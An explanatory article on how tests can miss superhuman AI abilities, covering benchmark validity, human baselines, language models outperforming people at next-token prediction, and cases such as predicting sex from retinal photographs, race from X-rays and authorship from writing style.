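# Superhuman AI Performance That Goes Unnoticed: How Tests Miss It and How It Can Be Measured

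## What counts as superhuman, and how can it go unnoticed?

Superhuman performance, in artificial intelligence (AI), means doing a task better than people do it. Chess programs have long been better than any human player, and AI systems have since overtaken people in many other fields. Researchers usually find this out by testing: they set a system and a group of people the same problems and compare the results. The comparison can fail. If nobody has tested an ability, or if the test conceals the difference between the system and the people, a system can be better than every human at something without anyone knowing. The opposite mistake also happens, and researchers sometimes announce superhuman results that do not hold up. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, blame both underestimation and hype on the lack of a clear way to define and measure general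 intelligence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of abilities that a person has.)

### How a benchmark works

Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks to lay readers as standardized tests, and most of them do resemble school exams. Each question or task is called an item. The answer key is the stored list of correct answers, usually written by people.

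A hypothetical benchmark tests how well AI systems recognise birds by their song. It has 200 recordings, and each recording is an item. An ornithologist has listened to them all and written down the species, and that list is the answer key. The testers play the recordings to an AI system, and a program compares the system's answers with the key. The score is the share that match, so a system with 170 matches scores 85%.

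A score of 85% means little on its own, because the recordings might be so clear that any child would get them right. So the testers play the same recordings to people, perhaps forty members of a birdwatching club, and use their average score of 72% as the human baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines because evaluators otherwise cannot tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

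Marking is harder when a task has many good answers. A program can't mark an essay by comparing it with a stored answer, so evaluators write a rubric that sets out several scoring levels and the criteria for each, and a person or a second AI model applies it. The same guidance warns that wanting to automate marking can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability they cared about.

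### Capability and performance

A score records performance, which is what a system did on particular test items, on one occasion, with the settings the testers chose. Capability is what the system can do under the best conditions anyone could give it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report performance as if it were capability, so that a good result on a set of mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". Users care much more about whether the system can do mathematics than about how it did on those problems.

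If a system solves a hard problem, and neither luck nor a leaked answer explains it, then it can solve that problem. Failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability, because a different instruction, more time or a calculator might have changed the outcome. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show its capability, through better prompts (the instructions a user types), tools, extra training or a larger budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

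A separate worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a benchmark of analogical reasoning has construct validity to the extent that scores on it predict analogical reasoning in general. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* sets a stricter condition. It requires that the ability exist independently of the test and that differences in the ability cause the differences in the answers. Prediction alone would not meet this condition. For example, shoe size predicts reading skill among schoolchildren because both grow with age, but differences in reading skill do not cause differences in shoe size.

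The bird benchmark could fail in the same way. If all the owl recordings came from a tape machine that added a crackle, a system could answer "owl" from the crackle without recognizing the call. If the marking program accepted only correctly spelled Latin names, the score would partly measure Latin spelling, and a superb listener with poor Latin would do badly.

### Better than whom, at what, under which conditions

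"Superhuman" has no definite meaning until someone states which people the system beats, at which task, and under which conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has the same problem because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed resource budget for comparisons.

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. A system that scores 85% on the bird benchmark beats the average club member, but it may well lose to a professional ornithologist and is even more likely to lose to the best listener alive. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts chess, where Deep Blue faced the champion Garry Kasparov, with natural language understanding (NLU), where researchers often estimated the human baseline naively or vaguely.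 For many benchmarks, Kearns uses "superhuman" to mean scoring above people's average accuracy. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a system can exceed typical people and still fall short of the best.

One widely used scheme makes the comparison explicit. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank performance by percentile, that is, by the share of people whom a system outperforms. Above a level 0 for software without AI, they define five levels:

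| Level | Name | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than 100% of people |

A system's rating in this table depends on who counts as "skilled." For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 scheme, propose a different group for their own tests: a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults cannot tell a chiffchaff from a wren by ear. The same answers to the same recordings might therefore place a mediocre bird-recognition system at the 95th percentile of this sample but at the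 40th percentile of experienced birdwatchers.

Level 5 is hard to verify because no experiment can include everyone. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. The uncertainty around a sample's top score is also hard to estimate. Morris and colleagues rely on judgement for their examples. They put AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, at level 5 because it outperforms the world's top scientists. They put the chess program Deep Blue at level 4 and the later program Stockfish at level 5. They also count as superhuman any ability that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, for which there is no human score to compare with. For most purposes, it is more practical to define superhuman loosely, as better than a stated group of people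 at a stated task under stated conditions. Level 5 is then the extreme case, in which the group is everyone.

A claim of superhuman performance needs to define the task as carefully as the people it compares the system with. The claim that a system recognises birdsong better than experts might be true for European songbirds in clean recordings and false for a rainforest at dawn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that performance is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, that the party making the claim chooses the set, and that the set can grow or shrink after the results are in. Sceptics can also shrink it by removing each task that a machine has mastered.

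The conditions of a comparison include time, tools and money. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. If a system can search the internet, a test of memory for historical facts becomes a test of searching, and the people need a search engine too. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people may use AI tools. Their example is the self-driving car, for which the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

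Cost matters because some abilities may be available only at a very high price. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the case of a capability that takes an impractical number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and adds that falling costs may soon make it practical. Sometimes a system seems unable to do a task only because nobody has paid for the attempt. Ease of use matters for a similar reason. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

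### Better, faster, cheaper or broader

A system that translates a contract as well as a good translator, but in four seconds and for a few cents, is faster and cheaper than the translator but no better at translating. Burnell and colleagues treat speed and correctness as separate measurements, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system approaches a problem.

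Quality can't always be separated from speed and cost. A driver who notices a pedestrian too late has failed at driving, so speed is part of quality for some tasks. Low cost can also improve quality, because a system that can make a thousand attempts and reliably check them will sometimes produce something better than a person would in one. Any claim of superhuman performance based on such a result has to include the budget for those attempts.

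A system can also exceed people in breadth. One that writes passable prose in eighty languages has a range that no person has, although in each of those languages many people write better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes AlphaFold however good its predictions are. It describes current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as ASI. Morris and colleagues rate breadth separately from performance, but only as "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two grades are too few and propose five.

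### Five ways to go unnoticed

A system may be better than a stated group of people at a stated task without anyone recording it. An invented example using the bird benchmark can illustrate each possible reason.

Nobody may test the task. Benchmarks cover what somebody thought worth testing and found a way to mark, and an ability outside them produces no score at all. *The system can tell a bird's age from its song, but the benchmark covers only species.*

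The test may be too easy. When the people and the system both score close to the maximum, the better of the two has no room to show its lead. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated once it can no longer tell the best systems apart. *Every recording is of a cuckoo, a crow or a cockerel, so the club scores 99% and the system 100%.*

The answer key may be wrong, or the judge may be. Wherever the system is right and the author of the key was mistaken, the system loses a point, and a judge who cannot follow a correct argument may reject it. *The ornithologist mistook a marsh warbler's imitation of a swallow for a swallow, and the system loses a point for "marsh warbler".*

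The human figure may be too high. It may come from unusually able people, or from people who worked under kinder conditions than the system did. *The club's "average" comes from its three best members, conferring and replaying each recording, so a system that beats every member singly appears to trail them.*

The test may fail to bring the ability out. Here the items, the key and the baseline can all be sound, and the testers still see less than the system has. *The testers demand an instant answer from a system that would beat every expert if it could first compare the likely species in writing.*

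These faults can occur together, and some reinforce each other. If the club members learned their birdsong from the ornithologist's own field guide, they share the ornithologist's mistakes and earn points for them, so one bad answer key lowers the system's score and raises the human baseline. Later researchers can check the recordings and answers for a wrong key or an inflated baseline, but they have no such records for an ability that nobody tested.

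All five can also make a system look better than it is. Gaps in testing hide weaknesses as readily as strengths. On easy items, a mediocre system ties with an excellent one. Mitchell lists contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data, among the reasons for inflated scores. A contaminated model can repeat errors in the answer key and be marked correct. Bored or badly paid participants set a human baseline that a system easily beats. Elicitation can inflate scores when testers keep adjusting their prompts on the same items until the prompts suit those items and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the items used for the reported score among the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes, and tells evaluators not to look at those items until they have finished tuning.

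## Are language models better than people at predicting text?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it predict each fragment from the ones before, then adjusting it to give the real continuation more probability next time. Language models therefore practise predicting text more than any other task, which makes it an obvious task for comparing them with people. For years nobody compared the two directly on ordinary web text, and the human score people cited was much better than the models' scores.

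### Tokens, log-loss and perplexity

Each model has a fixed list of these fragments, called tokens. The list for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 entries. A common word and the space before it are usually one token. Rarer words are split into several tokens, and punctuation marks and line breaks are tokens too. In English, a token averages four to five characters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025).

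Log-loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, and each halving of *p* adds one bit. The log-loss *L* is the average loss per token over the whole text, and perplexity is 2 to the power *L*. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

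Suppose that a text begins "The farmer fed the" and continues "horse some hay". Two predictors give these probabilities to the real words:

| Next token | Predictor A | Cost | Predictor B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| some | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| hay | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Average (log-loss) | | 2 bits | | 3 bits |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | 8 |

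B predicted "horse" better than A did and "some" equally well, but gave the last word, "hay", a probability close to zero. That one mistake made B's perplexity twice A's.

A simpler measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the predictor's top guess is correct. It ignores confidence, so a correct guess counts the same whether the predictor gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. People can easily name their top guess, so top-1 accuracy is much easier to measure in people than perplexity.

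### Where the human score of 12 came from

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess English text one character at a time. He used their guess counts to calculate limits on how predictable English is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that his participants were trying to find the right character, whereas a language model has to estimate the probability of every option. Shannon's experiment did not directly produce a human perplexity to compare with a model's.

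Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, estimated human perplexity indirectly. They trained two dozen models on newspaper text and had each complete 400 sentences from their first eight words. Then 288 crowd workers rated the completions, mixed with the original sentences, on a four-point scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". Each model's score was the number of "clearly human" ratings divided by the number of "clearly unhuman" ones. The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and scored 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' results and extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12.

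This study did not test how well people predict words. The figure of 12 is a guess at the perplexity a model would need for its sentences to pass as human, and it is far below the perplexity of any model the researchers had. Even among their best models, perplexity and score were only loosely related. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a slightly worse perplexity of 37.5 scored 2.60. Shen and colleagues saw support for their figure in Shannon's results, which they converted into a perplexity of 11.8 per word, but they used Shannon's lower limit. His upper limit, about 1.3 bits per character, gives a perplexity of about 140 by the same arithmetic.

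The number spread anyway. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro compared it with a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, which made people look much better at prediction. The two figures were for different collections of text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) thought this mismatch mattered little, but that the extrapolation made the comparison invalid. They also found that OpenAI had claimed, without giving a source, that people had a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word a reader can work out from the context.

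### The guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them then at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, built a website where people could play against the models. A player saw the start of a web page and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. After each guess, the site revealed the real token and the player guessed the next one. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the laboratory and members of a Facebook group. They were paid $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

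The players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a much smaller model, beat every player. It has 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

The players were at a disadvantage because people are not used to reading in tokens. A player who had the right word in mind could still lose the point by choosing the wrong fragment of it. The website refused strings that were not tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases in which the answer was invisible, such as a line break. In the revised version, published in a journal in 2024, Shlegeris and colleagues also repeated the analysis on whole words only. They kept a token if it began with a space, contained only letters and came before another token that began with a space. The gap between people and models shrank considerably on the 62%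 of tokens that remained.

The filter also removed many rare names, which models have a real advantage in predicting because they are trained on so much text. It is therefore hard to say how much of the original gap came from awkward tokens. The first version by Shlegeris and colleagues did not include this analysis, and one of the researchers later conceded in an online discussion that this version had slightly overstated the result. He remained confident that people predict text less well than even the smallest models in practical use.

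Lack of practice also handicapped the human players. A reader of the study remarked that the Go players AlphaGo beat had trained for years and were the best of a very large number of players. Nobody has trained that way to predict tokens. Seven players in the guessing game made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. So a few hours of practice do not help much, but this is little evidence of what a professional could do after ten years. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. The experiment shows that the models are better than intelligent, paid adults with a little practice.

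### Estimating people's perplexity

Models are trained to spread probability sensibly over all possible next tokens, and the guessing game doesn't measure that. A person cannot write down 50,000 probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed another game to infer the one that matters, the probability that a person gives to the true next token. Asking for it directly would reveal the true token, so the site showed a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token, one of them real, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. A player who puts 80% on the true token and 20% on the other thinks the other is a quarter as likely, so the ratio between them, *r*, is 0.25.

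These ratios are enough to calculate the probability a player gives the true token. The player's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, so the sum of *r* over every token in the vocabulary, counting the true token itself as 1, is 1 divided by that probability. Suppose only "hay", "grass" and "oats" could come next, "hay" is correct, and the player thinks it twice as likely as either of the others. The ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so the player's probability for "hay" is 1/2.

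With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for every token of text. But most tokens are implausible in any given place and add almost nothing to the total. Importance sampling estimates a large sum from a few terms, drawn mostly from the largest ones. The researchers had a small version of GPT-2 draw the alternatives, so that plausible tokens came up often. To keep those tokens from counting too heavily, they divided each ratio *r* by *g*, the model's probability of drawing that token. The average of *r*/*g* over the draws estimates the full sum.

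In the example, suppose the model draws "hay" 50% of the time, "grass" 40% and "oats" 10%. The values of *r*/*g* are 2 for "hay", 1.25 for "grass" and 5 for "oats". Ten typical draws contain five of "hay", four of "grass" and one of "oats", so their values add up to 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, an average of 2. This is the same total as before, and again gives a probability of 1/2.

The researchers did this at 120 places in the texts and averaged the results into a log-loss for people. To reduce noise, they estimated the difference between people's loss and GPT-2 small's, then added GPT-2 small's known loss. They also had to assume that all players would assign the same probabilities, because no single player answered enough questions about one passage. The data consisted of 1,640 comparisons.

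The players knew that a language model had supplied the false candidate. A player who thought the model's choices were as good as real text would have to answer 50% every time, and those answers would carry no information. To cancel the effect of how the candidates were chosen, the researchers weighted the score for each candidate by the probability that GPT-2 small gave it. A player then does best by answering as though the false candidate had been drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Some players found the scoring hard to understand.

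People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The researchers scored other models by the same procedure, and also tested them using only the 11 percentages available to the players, which ranged from 1% to 99%.

This estimate can err in either direction. With only about ten draws per passage, an important but rarely drawn token may never appear. If ten draws in the example gave five of "hay" and five of "grass", the average would fall to 1.63, and the player's probability for "hay" would come out at 0.62 instead of 0.5. Missing such tokens makes every predictor look better than it is, and the error grows the more the predictor differs from the model that makes the draws. When the researchers tried the method on a model very unlike GPT-2 small, with about 40 draws per passage, it understated the loss by up to half a bit. The differences they found between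 people and models were much larger than that.

Shlegeris and colleagues think poor calibration probably explains part of the high human figure. A calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions come true nine times in ten, but most people are not calibrated without training, and log-loss penalizes overconfidence severely, as predictor B's score on "hay" showed. The experiment therefore can't separate a poor sense of what comes next from a poor sense of percentages. Restricting the analysis to the 84 places where the answer was a whole word did not change the conclusion. The guessing game is better evidence of how well people predict text because it doesn't ask for percentages, and people lost that too.

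### Guessing letters instead

Shannon's original game doesn't require players to predict awkward tokens or state probabilities. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) repeated it with 184 volunteers, who saw the first 70 characters of a sentence from a news article and guessed each following character until they got it right. The number of guesses shows how a player ranks the characters but not how much more likely they think one is than another, so the method gives a range, here 0.60 to 1.20 bits per character. The best language model tested, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had a loss of about 0.72 on the same sentences, all published after its training data ended.

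The model is therefore near the better end of the human range, but not past it. However, the human figures are better than the typical volunteer's. Lavreniuk and colleagues removed 30 suspiciously good sessions, because some players said they could look the sentences up, and then dropped the worst 65% of the rest to exclude people who weren't trying. The upper human figure would have been 1.83 bits if they had kept that 65%, and 0.90 if they had dropped 80%. The model also saw capital letters and punctuation, which the volunteers did not. The results suggest that the model predicts text better than the typical volunteer, but they don't show how it compares with the best.

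Tests on short passages also miss one of the models' strengths, their ability to use long stretches of earlier text. Scheibner and colleagues gave models more and more preceding text from a large collection of web pages, and their log-loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters. The volunteers never saw more than a sentence, and the players in the perplexity experiment saw at most 120 tokens.

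### Was the contest fair?

When Shlegeris and colleagues posted their results online, one reader rejected the comparison, arguing that a language model receives text directly and has trained on exactly this task, while a person has to look at a screen, learn an unfamiliar game, turn a vague expectation into an explicit choice and click on it. The reader argued that the game measures people's skill at the game, and that the brain's unconscious prediction of language during reading or listening may be as good as a model's or better. Another reader replied that people also have to read the numbers before doing arithmetic, yet nobody denies that calculators are better at it. In practice, what matters is how well each side does with an interface that suits it.

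Both readers have a point, because they are discussing different claims. The calculator argument establishes that models predict text better than people can when asked to. It doesn't settle how well the brain predicts when nobody asks, but psychologists have a different kind of evidence for that. People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so reading times give some indication of what a reader expected, without the reader having to play a game or give percentages.

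For years, the better a language model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched human reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that this relation reversed in studies from about 2022 onward. Newer models find words more predictable than readers do, and the mismatch grows as the models improve. Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more of what they have read, and Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million by age 12. A model is therefore likely to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where many readers would expect only the name of a city. Models also keep the earlier text available without decay, so they can predict a name that last appeared thousands of words ago. When a passage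 repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people recall them much less exactly.

If this explanation is right, the brain's unconscious predictions are also less accurate than a modern model's, and the objection about the interface is much weaker. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary reading where nobody controlled what the readers knew or remembered.

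*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a rival explanation, that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before. A reader's eyes typically stay on a word for less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully processed the preceding text. In recordings of 470 readers, these statistics tracked reading times better than statistics about longer word sequences did. Language models' predictions also matched reading times best at about the stage of training when they most resembled these simple statistics. If so, reading times might miss the slower, better predictions that people make from the meaning of a text.

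Those slower predictions show up when people have time to think of a word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models' predictions with the answers of at least 100 people to each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Larger models matched people's answers more closely, but they spread probability across too many words. When three in four people gave the same word, the best-matching model gave it a probability of only about 25%. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the trend continues in today's much larger ones. It does show that models can get worse at matching readers' eye movements without getting worse at matching their considered guesses.

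### Why a better predictor can be a worse writer

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than a person, so anyone who judged it by its prose had little reason to suspect that it was better than people at anything. Some readers of the study thought it was misleading to call such a model superhuman at "language modelling", because people want language models to write. Log-loss, which AI developers now debate as a common measure for their systems, instead measures how well a model predicts text.

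A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones, including those a writer would never choose. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a model in training must therefore devote some of its capacity to features that help predict the next token but hardly affect whether a text makes sense. For example, knowing whether an author writes "that's" or "that is", or puts two spaces after a full stop, improves prediction by a fraction of a bit each time the choice comes up, though a human reader scarcely notices these habits.

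Predicting a text can also require knowledge that its writer never needed. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Someone can choose a sentence, compute its hash, and write down the hash followed by the sentence. To predict the sentence, a model would have to reverse the hash. The results section of a scientific paper is a less extreme case. The scientists only had to report what happened in their experiment, but a model has to work it out from the description of the method.

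Errors matter more when a model writes than when it predicts an existing text. In prediction, the real next token replaces the model's guess every time, so a bad guess adds a few bits to its loss and the model continues from what the human author wrote. When the model writes, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. For example, if it lets a dead character speak on page two, the rest of the story has to follow from that scene.

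## Which superhuman abilities were found late or by accident?

GPT-2 had been out for three years before a comparison showed that it was better than people at predicting text. Several other abilities were also found late or by chance, often because someone was looking for something else or trying out a new model for fun. The evidence of how well the machines perform is mostly sound, but the evidence for people is much weaker because in most cases nobody gave them the same task.

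### A patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

A neural network can usually tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient is male or female, which doctors have not learned to do despite examining retinas since the mid-1800s. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues discovered this while looking for a cheap way to estimate the risk of heart disease, and reported it in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). Doctors calculate that risk from facts such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, but medical records often lack some of them. The team, mostly at Google, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to see how many of these facts could be recovered from the retina alone.

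The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the network made yes-or-no predictions. For sex, it is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen woman's photograph as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The network scored 0.97 in two separate groups of patients, one British and one American. It also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average in the British group, where guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by 7.1 years.

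The team reused the training procedure of an earlier system for detecting diabetic eye disease but changed what the network had to predict. Anyone with such a system and the patients' records could have run the same experiment. No program could identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph until somebody trained one to do so, so people had overlooked a signal in the photographs rather than an ability of an existing system.

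Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (June 2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Doctors replicated it the next year without writing any code. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues uploaded 173,819 photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of patients correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different model of camera at a London eye hospital. Most of the loss came from diseased eyes. The network was correct for 85.4% of patients with a healthy fovea, the central spot of sharpest vision, and 69.4% of those with a damaged one. For one test image, it predicted the patient's genetic sex, which differed from their recorded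 sex.

Neither team tested eye doctors. Korot and colleagues state that retina specialists cannot readily do the task. That is believable, but specialists have never had a reason to learn it, since they can see the patient. With practice and feedback, they might learn to do it to some extent. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which a simple statistical model reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. It used features that a person can measure, such as the path of the arteries and the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), which is more oval in women on average. The network's score is well above that, although the two figures come from different groups of patients. When Poplin's team mapped the regions that most influenced their network, the optic disc was prominent for sex, but in 2026 *Association between fundus sex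 index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the prediction elusive.

This case passes the usual checks and lacks only a human score. The test patients were not in the networks' training data, the result held at another hospital, and two teams obtained it independently.

### Recorded race from X-rays

Some AI systems that read chest X-rays wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than White patients, even when they receive only the X-ray. Radiologists believed that X-rays don't show a patient's race, so it was unclear how the systems could treat the groups differently. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural networks could recognise race from the images. They used patients' self-reported race as the label, and treated race as a social category, not a biological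 one.

The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that contributed no training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

A network might manage this indirectly. If Black patients in the data were heavier or had more heart disease, it could detect weight or disease and never use anything else. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tried to predict race from these facts without the image, and also altered the images themselves. These are their AUCs for distinguishing Black patients from the others, across several collections of images:

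| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | 0.94–0.96 |
| Unaltered X-ray | 0.98–0.99 |

The networks didn't depend much on any single part of the picture either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, cut each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks on one square at a time. Networks trained on a top square distinguished White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the bottom middle square. Networks also kept most of their accuracy on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays.

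Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether systems built for other purposes had picked up the same information. They froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to read race from its existing computations. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so networks like this one already contained the information before anyone looked for it. Some newer tests have found a much weaker effect. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.62 for a disease-detection network on images from a different hospital, and less once the images were cropped to the lungs.

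Researchers have since mostly studied what the networks detect. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. At a second hospital, the networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85, but race less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71. Predicting race from a list of each patient's illnesses, without the video, gave an AUC of 0.62. The team then varied the share of men in each racial group in the training data. When the shares were equal, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex, as they made the White group more male and the other group more female, because the network could use sex as a substitute for race.

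Chest X-rays may contain similar substitutes. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reached an AUC of 0.77 using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the effect to how the X-ray was taken, and Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, also attribute it to confounders. Gichoya's team also found that the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained on data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases. It is hard to say how much of this fall the diseases explain, because matching the groups may have left fewer images to learn from.

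Whether predicting race from X-rays counts as a superhuman ability depends on how the task is defined. Networks can predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray far better than chance, even at hospitals whose data was not used in training, but it is not established that they do so from anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues report no human scores, only what they call a tacit belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. If exposure settings turn out to explain much of the result, a radiologist with a table of those settings might do better than that belief suggests.

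### Who wrote this?

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) drew attention to language models' ability to infer personal attributes from ordinary posts on online forums. For example, a complaint about a particular tram line can give away the writer's city. People can make such inferences too, and the models' advantage is mainly their lower cost.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) extended this from inferring attributes to identifying people by name. The researchers found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the correct names were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. A separate AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and gave a wrong name 25 times, costing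 $1 to $4 per profile.

These users were easy targets because they had published the link themselves and had no reason to be careful. The link might also have been in a model's training data. Lermen and colleagues discuss both problems. They also ran their agent on interviews that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released with the interviewees' names removed. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent correctly identified nine, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. The researchers did not give human investigators the same test, but they estimate that the work would take an investigator hours. They agree with Staab's team that the models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise. The system is therefore faster and cheaper than people at this task, but it has not been shown to be better.

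Naming an author from style, when the passage contains few personal facts, is harder to explain as simple detective work. Whenever a new model comes out, the journalist Kelsey Piper pastes in some of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. In April 2026 she tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 (Piper, 2026, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*). The model named her from 125 words of a draft column, and also from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. OpenAI's and Google's models mostly guessed other writers. The previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to someone else a week earlier, so the ability was at most days old when Piper found it.

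To guard against leaks, she used a mode without memory, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and sent the text through the API, which bypasses the chat product. Stored information did skew one reader's first attempts. The model kept naming other writers, all of whom were on a list of favourites saved in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

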